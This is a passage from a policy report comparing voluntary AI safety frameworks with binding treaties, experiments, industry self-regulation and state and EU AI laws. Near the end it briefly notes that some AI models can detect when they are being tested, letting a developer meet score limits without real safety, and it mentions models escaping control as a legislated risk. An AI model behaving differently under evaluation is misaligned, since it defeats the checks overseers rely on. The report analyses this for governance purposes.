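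This is close to the situation AI companies describe when they add competitor clauses. The five governments knew when they joined that Russia was outside the treaty, just as Anthropic knew in 2023 that some rivals had no framework. They later changed their view of how much the limit would disadvantage them. Norway, which also borders Russia, faced a similar choice and stayed.

The exits also resemble the company record, in which promises often lasted until their first serious test. Five of the treaty's more than 160 members, about 3%, left in one year, after 26 years in which none did. An average over those 27 years would badly underestimate how likely the members with the most reason to leave were to do so in 2025.

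The departures were far more public than any change to a safety framework. The governments had to explain their reasons to the other members and to the UN Security Council, and national parliaments debated and voted on leaving, with Finland's voting 157 to 18 in favor. About nine months passed between the first joint announcement, in March 2025, and the first exits, whereas a company can publish a weaker framework and apply it the same day.

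The effects of Finland's compliance also outlasted its legal duty. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines under the treaty, so on the day it left, it had almost none to use and had to arrange new production. By contrast, a company that has only delayed a model's release can release it as soon as it drops the promise.

The treaty's strictest exit rule barred members from leaving during an armed conflict, so Ukraine, the member under the most pressure, could not complete a withdrawal while it was fighting Russia. In July 2025, it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text does not provide for suspension. A strict withdrawal clause can evidently lead a desperate state into a legal dispute without making it comply.

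### How the United States left the Paris Agreement twice

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. A party could not give notice in its first three years and then had to wait another year to leave, so the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, 41 months after the announcement and one day after Trump lost the presidential election. President Biden rejoined the agreement, effective 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. The three-year wait had already run out, so this exit took only 12 months.

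The length of a notice period can determine whether a country leaves at all. If the agreement had required 15 months' notice instead of 12, the first exit would have taken effect in February 2021, and Biden could have cancelled it before then. But the delay did more to prolong US membership than to keep the country implementing the agreement. When Trump announced the first exit, he said the United States would immediately stop implementing the agreement, and his administration was already dismantling domestic climate rules.

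Those rules were not treaty obligations. The Paris Agreement requires each country to set a climate target and report on it, but lets the country choose the target and does not legally require it to be met. A government could fulfil most of its duties while doing little about emissions, so leaving mattered less than news coverage made it seem. The Seoul commitments have a similar structure, since each company writes its own thresholds.

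President Obama had joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, which made it easy for each later president to reverse the decision. Senate approval might have helped, but it would not have been a reliable safeguard. In January 2026, Trump also ordered the United States to leave the 1992 climate convention on which the agreement rests, even though the Senate had approved that convention.

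Almost every other country stayed in the agreement both times the United States left, so the agreement has been much more durable than American membership. That durability would be less reassuring for an AI treaty, where a single departing state might be home to most of the leading companies.

### How New START lapsed

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. According to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, the treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, the two sides extended it for five years in February 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. The text allowed no second extension. In the statistics, this would be a planned ending, which Koremenos thinks researchers should not count as a failure.

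The treaty had weakened long before it expired. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the caps. Sources differ on whether it did. The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Washington never accused Russia of exceeding them, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". These accounts can both be true, because the assessment stops short of an accusation, and the matter was hard to settle without inspections.

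Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's former chief American negotiator, thinks the binding caps still restrained Russia. The Pulse of NH quotes her as saying they "placed the brakes" on any attempt to build up deployed weapons. That seems broadly right if the 2024 excess was real but small. The treaty may still have limited both arsenals, even though it was partly suspended and its inspection system had collapsed.

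In September 2025, President Putin proposed replacing New START's binding limits with a voluntary arrangement in which both sides would keep to the main caps for another year. Trump called it a "good idea" but never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month understanding. The Kremlin confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not.

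Six days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Russian parliament that the country was observing the treaty's caps, but "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This is a competitor clause, and a fairly simple one, since there is only one competitor and the limit is a number. But the treaty's data exchanges and inspections have ended too, so each side has to judge the other's compliance from its own intelligence.

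The United States wanted a treaty that also covered China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START had left out. Liang reports that the American arms control official Thomas DiNanno called Russia's advantage in those weapons intolerable. PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* notes that China refused to negotiate at this stage because its arsenal is much smaller, although it urged Washington to accept Russia's offer. Technology and the growth of a third nuclear power had made New START less attractive, but no replacement was ready.

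There was still no replacement by December 2026. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said the two governments were not discussing the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*,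 2026).

New START took about 21 months from the first round of negotiations to entry into force. If talks on a successor had started the day after the Shenzhen summit and gone equally fast, the new treaty would have become binding in August 2028, two and a half years after the old one expired.

The United States could end its binding limits by letting the treaty expire and not agreeing to new ones. To withdraw, it would have had to give notice and claim that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. An AI treaty with a fixed term would have the same weakness, which its drafters could reduce by making renewal automatic unless a member objects, although this would keep outdated rules in force for longer.

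### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. GPPi, a policy institute in Berlin, says the negotiations took roughly two years. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

Each party must take measures to ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must set up independent oversight and report to the other parties within two years of joining. The duties are mostly general, such as ensuring "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", and each party implements them through its own legal system.

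Parties must apply the Council of Europe's convention (2024) to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other private activity, a party only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it will do, and it can amend that declaration at any time.

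Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to private companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the principles to companies through its existing AI Act. Under a draft of the EU's decision to join, published by EU Monitor, the EU would implement the convention "exclusively" through that act and other existing EU law. The convention therefore requires little that the EU was not already doing, which would make it a shallow treaty in Downs and colleagues' sense.

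States can amend their declarations, which gives them some of the freedom that companies have over their frameworks. A party that had declared it would apply the principles to companies could switch to vaguer measures of its own. But it would have to make the change by formal notice to the Council of Europe, and it would still have to address the risks. Amending the convention itself is far harder, because every party has to accept the change.

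The convention would do little about the dangers that safety frameworks are meant to address. It excludes national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore mostly does not cover the stage before release, when a pause pledge matters most because a company is deciding whether to go on developing a dangerous model.

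Leaving would also be easy. A party needs no reason, and its exit takes effect three to four months after notice, on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Finke proposes a notice period about as short for a treaty limiting frontier AI, though that treaty would be much more demanding.

### Why the convention does not yet bind anyone

Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it enters into force. The EU became the first to ratify it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it does not count towards the three because it is not a member of the Council of Europe.

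The Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force, 27 months after it opened for signature. It takes effect at least three months after its fifth ratification, so it could have been in force on 1 December 2026 only if the fifth had arrived by the end of August. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and still only one ratification, and the database normally records new ratifications within about a month.

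Governments have kept signing the Council of Europe's AI convention, but slowly. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories after the first year, and four more countries signed over the next nine months. None of the 20 countries has ratified it, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway, which have few obvious reasons to object to the content.

The Dutch Treaty Database also still listed the United States as a signatory. The Biden administration signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, and the Trump administration does not seem to have formally withdrawn the signature. The signature has very little practical effect, because the convention places no obligations on American companies unless the United States ratifies it. China has not signed the convention.

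The EU's ratification involved a kind of public decision that no company framework has faced. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, and European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the vote as 455 in favour, 101 against and 74 abstentions. Anyone who later wants the EU to leave will have to explain what has changed. But a recorded vote is fairly weak protection on its own, as the parliaments that left the landmine ban showed.

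### Political understandings in November 2026

Governments can agree on AI much faster if they do not try to bind themselves. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement (Voice of America, 2026).

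These political understandings bind neither country. They are also less definite than a company's safety framework because they have no shared text. If China or the United States later lets an AI system make a military decision alone, the other could not cite agreed wording that its rival had broken. Reuters reports that Putin said the separate three-way declaration on peace and nuclear risks set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

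Eleven days later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact is still a proposal, and as described it would be a set of political principles that countries would not ratify and could ignore without legal penalty.

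Starting with a non-binding compact is reasonable, because it could give governments a common vocabulary and a place to negotiate. Governments agreed on a general ozone convention in 1985 that required no cuts in any chemical, then followed it with the Montreal Protocol two years later. However, the ozone convention was a treaty, and its members were already planning talks on specific controls. A compact also risks delaying firmer rules. Business Quarter (2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, so British companies could be waiting for a binding law until governments agree on those principles.

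### Months to rewrite a framework, years to bind a state

The delay before a treaty binds anyone is one of the main drawbacks of choosing a binding agreement. The table divides this delay into negotiation and the wait after signing. For the Paris Agreement and the AI convention, the signing date is the day the text opened for signature.

| Treaty | Start of talks to signing | Signing to entry into force |
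|---|---|---|
| New START | 11 months | 10 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months | 15 months |
| Landmine ban | 14 months | 15 months |
| ABM Treaty | 30 months | 4 months |
| Paris Agreement | 52 months | 6 months |
| INF Treaty | 72 months | 6 months |
| AI convention | About 24 months | 27 months so far |

New START was the quickest treaty overall, taking 21 months to become binding. The company promises that changed in the safety frameworks had a median lifetime of 16 months, so more than half of them would have been made and changed in less time than that. Anthropic has published eight revised versions of its framework since the AI convention opened for signature. It also dropped its pause pledge almost three months before the convention received its first ratification.

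The number of ratifications required is probably not holding the AI convention back. The landmine ban needed 40 and entered into force in 15 months. Governments joined quickly because campaigners and a group of committed states pressed them to, and because joining gave them an achievement they could point to. The AI convention has no comparable campaign behind it, and the EU already has its own AI law.

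A treaty that starts slowly can still be changed quickly. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stricter deadlines in 1990 and 1992, and both sets took effect in under a year. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also allows states to agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications. An AI treaty that combined provisional application with adjustable technical limits could keep up with the technology much better than the current convention. But negotiators would still have to agree on the first set of limits, which took six years for the INF Treaty, with only two countries negotiating.

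## Experiments and other industries where both kinds of promise were tried

States and AI companies have promised very different things, which makes it hard to compare how long their promises last. Experimenters can remove this difference by giving all participants the same problem and changing only how binding a promise is. A few industries allow a rougher comparison, because either a law replaced a voluntary commitment or some firms made a commitment and their competitors did not.

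### A promise and a contract in the same game

The most direct comparison is in *Binding Contracts, Non-Binding Promises and Social Feedback in the Intertemporal Common-Pool Resource* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2020). In the paper's first experiment, 90 students in Zurich played in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every student divided 100 units between two investments. One returned 35% but cost every member of the group 2% of the amount invested, in that round and in every later one. The other returned 5% and harmed nobody.

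A student who put everything into the harmful investment in the first round earned an extra 30 units. The damage cost that student 2 units a round, or 20 over the whole game, leaving a net gain of 10, but it cost the other four students 80 units between them. If everyone chose the harmful investment in every round, each student ended with 800 units, compared with 1,050 if nobody did.

Some groups played without any rules. In others, students could publicly promise to use only the harmless investment, but they could still break the promise. In a third set of groups, students could sign a contract. If all five members signed, a computer made the harmless investment for them in every round.

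| Situation | Average put into the harmless investment, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No rules | 26.3 |
| Promise offered: all students | 35.0 |
| Promise offered: students who promised | 44.3 |
| Promise offered: students who did not | 24.5 |
| Contract offered: all groups | 53.8 |
| Contract offered but not signed by everyone | 30.8 |
| Contract in force | 100 |

The students who promised started with much higher harmless investments than everyone else, but these fell by about 7.6 units a round, roughly twice as fast as in the groups without rules. By the last three rounds, the students who had promised behaved no better than the others. The decline began immediately, so cheating near the end of the game can explain only part of it. For every 100 units the rest of the group put into the harmful investment, a student put about 8 fewer into the harmless one in the next round, which resembles the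 effect of a mild, unwritten competitor clause.

The contract's higher average comes entirely from the four of twelve groups in which every member signed. In the other eight, at least one member refused, and the group then did about as badly as if it had no rules. Only a quarter of the students refused, but that was enough to block the contract in most groups. The binding promise never decayed in the groups that made it, but these were a minority. No treaty is quite this secure, because states have to carry out their own obligations, whereas a computer did this for the students.

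### Groups that choose to bind themselves

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let groups decide repeatedly whether to accept a binding rule. They recruited 164 people in Amsterdam, who played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player received 20 points a round and could contribute any number of them to a common project. In one version, each point contributed paid 0.4 points to every member of the group, so the giver lost 0.6 points but the group as a whole gained.

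In some groups, players could first say whether they were willing to bind themselves. The willing players then voted. If they all agreed, they had to contribute everything they had, while anyone who had stayed out could still contribute nothing.

Without the option to bind themselves, groups' average contributions fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the last. With it, they rose from 9.8 to a peak of 15.3 in round 18, then dropped to 11 at the end. When the researchers raised the return from 0.4 to 0.65 points, groups without the option did much better, and its overall advantage shrank to 1.7 points (14.1 against 12.4), which was not statistically significant. The option helped more when the temptation to hold back was stronger.

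Players strongly disliked binding themselves while someone else stayed free. With the lower return, if three of the four bound themselves, each earned about 23 points, more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed, but the player who stayed out could earn 44. Groups went ahead 69% of the time when all four players were willing, but only 23% of the time when exactly three were. The other groups of three gave up a small gain to deny the outsider a large one. AI companies and governments often say they will accept limits only if their rivals do too, and this result suggests they may mean it even where a partial agreement would leave them better off.

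A failed attempt may also do harm. In the version with the higher return, players contributed 8.5 points when their group had failed to bind itself, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option. The difference was marginally significant, and the groups that failed may have had less cooperative members from the start. Still, the result is some reason to worry that failed treaty talks could weaken voluntary restraint.

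These groups were small, and larger ones did much worse. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld repeated the experiment with groups of four, eight and twelve, and the groups of eight and twelve almost never managed to bind themselves. Most players were happy to go ahead if nearly everyone was willing, but a few objected strongly, and a larger group was more likely to contain one of them. The rules required the willing players to be unanimous, so one objection was enough to stop the group from binding itself.

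Four frontier companies might therefore reach a binding agreement more easily than the twenty that signed the Seoul commitments. Treaties are less fragile than the agreements in these games, because most can enter into force without every state that negotiated them. An AI treaty that needed the consent of every country with a large AI industry would lose that advantage.

### Ambitious promises need penalties

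*Non-binding agreements in public goods experiments* (Dannenberg, 2016) compared non-binding agreements to contribute everything with non-binding agreements to contribute only a minimum. When players could not punish one another, groups formed the ambitious agreements at the start, but some members broke them and cooperation collapsed. The modest agreements worked better in this setting because groups were more likely to make and keep them. When players could punish one another, the ambitious agreements worked better and produced very high cooperation.

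This supports Anthropic's argument that a weaker promise it will keep is better than a pledge to pause that it won't keep, but only if there are no penalties. It is equally good evidence for keeping the strict pledge and adding a penalty.

Under the Paris Agreement, each country's climate targets are supposed to become stricter over time. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect in the voluntary provision* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) tested a rule that pledges could never fall. The rule reduced cooperation, presumably because people promise less at the start if they know they cannot go back. It worked better when combined with a binding minimum for everyone, set by the lowest common denominator. A rule that AI companies could never loosen a safety framework might similarly lead them to write weaker frameworks.

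Peer pressure is a milder substitute for penalties. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (2016), 195 German students played a game in groups of five. Each player had 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 15 expensive chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player in the group €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each player lost €20, and every chip above 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points. Above 50, contributing an expensive chip therefore cost a player €1 but was worth €0.45 to that player and €2.25 to the group as a whole.

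The players set a group target, pledged individual amounts and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions of the game, they also graded one another after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. Grading raised targets and pledges more reliably than it raised contributions. Without grading, groups gave about 58 chips on average, leaving an 84% chance of disaster. When players knew they would grade one another at the end, groups gave about 69 chips, and the chance fell to 62%. Even this difference was of borderline statistical significance, and earlier grading had no significant effect on contributions.

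High pledges did not reliably predict how much a group would give. The six worst groups pledged about 75 chips on average, but none gave more than 50. Players also judged themselves leniently. In the version with grading at the end, they gave one another an average grade of 3.6 and themselves 2.4, on a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). Companies that report on their own compliance probably have a similar bias, and their reports also affect their business.

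Review may work only when the whole group can see it. In a second experiment, with another 90 students, Przepiorka and Diekmann let players rate one another's choices. The ratings significantly increased cooperation when the whole group saw them, but had no effect when only the rated player did.

### How voters react to a broken promise

Public anger is one of the few penalties for breaking a voluntary commitment. *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2019) tested how much Americans care about such promises by asking 2,230 of them to imagine future US climate policies. Some read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25%, while others read that it had stayed out and pledged nothing.

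When the alternative was doing nothing, 64% of people supported a 25% cut costing households $32 a month, and the pledge raised that to 78%. When the alternative was a 10% cut costing $10 a month, the pledge raised support for the larger cut from 36% to 65%. When the larger cut cost $128 a month, the pledge raised support from 19% to 45%, so most people would still have broken the promise.

Tingley and Tomz also told some respondents, but not others, that the agreement was voluntary. This made no difference. People may have assumed it was voluntary anyway, or they may think a promise should be kept whatever its legal status. If the second explanation is right, a treaty does not automatically bring more public pressure than a pledge.

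A pledge to cut emissions by only 10% reduced support for a 25% cut from 36% to 28%, because the 10% cut now counted as keeping a promise. A weak safety framework could likewise make limited safeguards look sufficient because the company has met its own standard.

*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, by Tingley and Tomz, describes a separate experiment that measured the reactions of 2,884 Americans after the government had acted. Every respondent read that the United States had pledged a 25% cut.

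| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, the government got most of the credit for keeping its promise even though it delivered only a fifth of what it had pledged. Criticism reduced support for partial compliance by 22 points, but by only 8 when the government apologised and promised to do more. Most AI companies that have weakened their commitments have also kept part of them. These results suggest the public would be fairly forgiving of them unless a watchdog made the shortfall widely known, and that a contrite explanation would win back much of the lost support.

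### Whether students and voters can stand in for companies

Non-binding agreements have also had little effect among people who are not students. Dannenberg and Martinsson (2015), in *The Effect of Nonbinding Agreements on Cooperation among Forest User Groups*, ran a single-round game with 234 villagers in Nepal and Ethiopia who shared forests in everyday life. Letting them make an agreement left contributions in Nepal at about 61% of what people had, and raised them in Ethiopia from 44% to 50%. The villagers cooperated more than students usually do, but most of that cooperation did not depend on an agreement.

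Companies differ from both groups in some ways that could make them less likely to keep a promise and others that could make them more likely. A student who breaks a promise may feel guilty, and Przepiorka and Diekmann expected guilt to make promises work. In a company, many people share the decision, and some of them owe duties to shareholders. Training a frontier model also costs far more than the sums at stake in a laboratory, so a company has more reason to calculate. But a company has a reputation that lasts longer than ten rounds, employees who may resign or talk to journalists, and no certain date on which its dealings with others will end.

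The games cannot show whether companies abandon their promises faster or slower than students do, because a round does not correspond to any number of months. They do show fairly convincingly that people keep voluntary promises at first, then stop when they notice that others are not keeping theirs.

The surveys are weaker evidence about how companies behave. They record what people say about an imaginary government, while a company answers to customers and investors, who may never hear about a broken promise or may not care.

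### European carmakers before and after the law

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that the average new car its members sold in the European Union would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009. The commitment was voluntary, but the Commission had made clear that it would propose a law if the industry failed.

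Carmakers delivered only roughly 70% of the promised reduction, with the average for all new cars at about 154 grams in 2008. In April 2009 the EU adopted a regulation that limited the average new car to 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. The table uses official EU figures.

| Period | Rule | Average emissions (g/km) | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | Voluntary promise from 1998 | 186 to 172 | −3 |
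| 2000–2006 | Voluntary promise | 172 to 161 | −2 |
| 2006–2009 | Law announced in 2007 and adopted in 2009 | 161 to 146 | −5 |
| 2009–2015 | Binding limit for 2015 | 146 to 120 | −4 |
| 2015–2019 | Same limit, already met | 120 to 122 | +1 |

Progress slowed during the voluntary period, even as the deadline approached, then more than doubled in speed around the time the Commission announced it would legislate. Carmakers met the 2015 limit two years early. Emissions then rose slightly until 2020, when a stricter limit began to apply and the average fell about 12% in one year. The timing of both drops is good evidence that the law changed what companies sold.

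Other things changed at the same time. Oil prices reached a record in 2008, the recession that followed pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and governments paid people to scrap old ones. France and other countries also began taxing cars according to their emissions. These changes probably explain a good part of the fall between 2007 and 2009, but they do not explain the steady decline up to 2015 or the sudden drop in 2020 well.

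A more serious problem is that the official figures came from laboratory tests, which manufacturers learned to exploit. The International Council on Clean Transportation (2016), a research group, estimated in *From Laboratory to Road* that real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% for cars sold in 2001 and about 42% for those sold in 2015. On these estimates, official emissions fell by 30% over that period, while real emissions fell by 8%, from about 185 grams to 170. The binding rule made companies meet the official target but was much less successful at reducing real emissions.

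One strength of the penalties was that they grew with a manufacturer's sales, which avoided the weakness of a fixed fine in the repeated game. From 2019, a manufacturer had to pay €95 for each gram above its limit, multiplied by the number of cars it sold. One that sold a million cars and exceeded its limit by 10 grams would owe €950 million.

The EU has also relaxed the law under pressure. In 2025, when many manufacturers risked missing a new limit, it let them average their emissions over three years instead of meeting the limit in the first. But no carmaker could have made that change alone, and the European Parliament and the member states had to approve it publicly.

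### What Responsible Care improved

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful comparison because only some firms joined. It began in Canada in 1985. The American industry association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. For many years, the association did not require independent checks or publish how well each member was doing.

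King and Lenox (2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other American chemical firms, using federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Dirtier firms were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership improved their image. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

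A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme between 1988 and 2001. The result was even less favourable, as joining appeared to raise toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

But the same researchers found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that the programme cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, kills its workers and leads to lawsuits, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. The programme had the same members and the same lack of sanctions in both cases, but it seems to have worked where keeping the promise also protected the firm.

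In the mid-2000s, the American association made independent certification a condition of membership. All three studies use earlier data, so they are evidence against unchecked self-regulation but don't test whether outside checks fixed it. Certifiers mainly examine whether a firm has the right management procedures, and a firm can have these without polluting less. An audit of whether an AI company followed its own safety framework would have the same limitation.

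### Climate targets that disappeared

Many companies have promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a particular year. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020.

| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

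Among the firms that reported a result, only 12% missed their target. If every firm that stopped reporting also missed its target, the failure rate would be 39%. The true figure is presumably in between, since firms may stop reporting to hide a failure, but also because they merged or replaced an old target with a stricter one.

A success rate of at least 61% is better than a sceptic might expect from promises with no legal force. But firms chose their own targets, so many may have been easy to meet, and the pandemic reduced emissions in the year the targets ended.

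Jiang and colleagues also found that firms that announced targets received better press coverage and higher environmental ratings. Firms that missed their targets had no significant fall in share price, press coverage or ratings, and their shareholders did not submit significantly more environmental proposals. In the surveys, by contrast, people cared about broken promises once someone had told them. A company that gets credit for making a promise and isn't penalized for dropping it has little reason to promise only what it can deliver.

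### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a shared commitment, in April 2021 with the support of the United Nations Environment Programme. They promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set 2030 targets within 18 months of joining. Membership grew to more than 140 banks.

In October 2022, nineteen American state attorneys general opened an investigation into the six largest US banks over their membership in a climate alliance. Republicans in Congress argued that such alliances were cartels, which exposed members to the risk of antitrust lawsuits. All six banks nevertheless stayed for another two years.

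The largest US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance soon after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Goldman Sachs left first, on 6 December, and JPMorgan left last, on 7 January 2025. Large Canadian and Japanese banks followed within months. In April, the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's central requirement, that their targets align with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The alliance suspended its activities in August and closed on 3 October 2025, after about four and a half years.

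When they left, several banks said they would keep their own climate targets, but Wells Fargo abandoned its net-zero target for lending within about two months. A treaty with a one-year notice period would at least have kept the American banks in until the end of 2025, although the same political pressure would have continued.

The alliance may not have changed much even while it lasted. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, compared banks that had made net-zero commitments with others and found that the committed banks had not cut lending to the high-emission sectors they had targeted. If so, the promise had cost the banks little business, and they gave it up once membership itself became politically damaging.

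The antitrust argument would also apply to AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down. A government could accuse them of restricting output, as American politicians accused the banks. A law or treaty that required the slowdown would largely remove this risk, an advantage binding rules would have even if no company were tempted to cheat.

### Which promises decay, and where AI differs

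Who benefits from a promise is probably the best single predictor of whether a company will keep it. Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution. AI companies likewise have more to gain from preventing the theft or well-publicized misuse of their own models than from delaying a release because the whole industry is moving too fast.

Publicity helps, but mainly when someone can act on it. Carmakers missed their target even though everyone could see that they were going to. Unlike with the corporate climate targets, the Commission was watching and had threatened a law. An AI company whose broken promise leads only to a critical report is closer to the firms in Jiang and colleagues' study than to the carmakers.

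Shared promises carry another risk, because each departure makes the next one easier. The six American banks stayed through two years of investigations, then left within about a month of one another. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one exit would matter more than it did among 140 banks.

AI differs most from these industries in how hard it is to measure compliance. Carbon dioxide is measured in grams, a fixed unit, yet carmakers still found ways to emit much less in tests than on the road. There is far less agreement on how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A developer could therefore meet a binding limit on a test score without making its model safe. A limit on computing power would be harder to game, but computing power is a cruder measure of danger.

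The timescales also differ. Almost eleven years passed between the carmakers' promise and the EU law that replaced it, and the delay caused some extra emissions that later cuts could partly offset. An AI developer could go through many generations of models in that time. If one of them caused a catastrophe, a stricter rule for the next generation would come too late to prevent it.

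## Laws that turn company pledges into duties

A treaty on AI would apply to companies only through national or regional law, and some governments have passed such laws without a treaty. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws making parts of the voluntary safety frameworks compulsory. As of December 2026, only the Californian and European framework duties are in force.

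### What the four laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without human oversight, or a model escaping control.

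New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this text. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) differs by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make further rules. California did not give its supervising agency such broad power, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

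Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's rules on frameworks, including the requirement to comply with its own framework. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

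The EU AI Act directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes how a company can show that it complies. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act in some other way.

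| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general, with oversight by the financial services office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Most duties from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
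| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |

These laws address some of the failures that outside audits found. A large developer can no longer ignore a deadline for publishing a framework, as several Seoul signatories did. If a company released a model that exceeded a limit in its own framework, as xAI did in August 2025, California could now fine it. SB 53 also protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a violation, which matters because outsiders can rarely see a breach.

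### A company can still rewrite its framework

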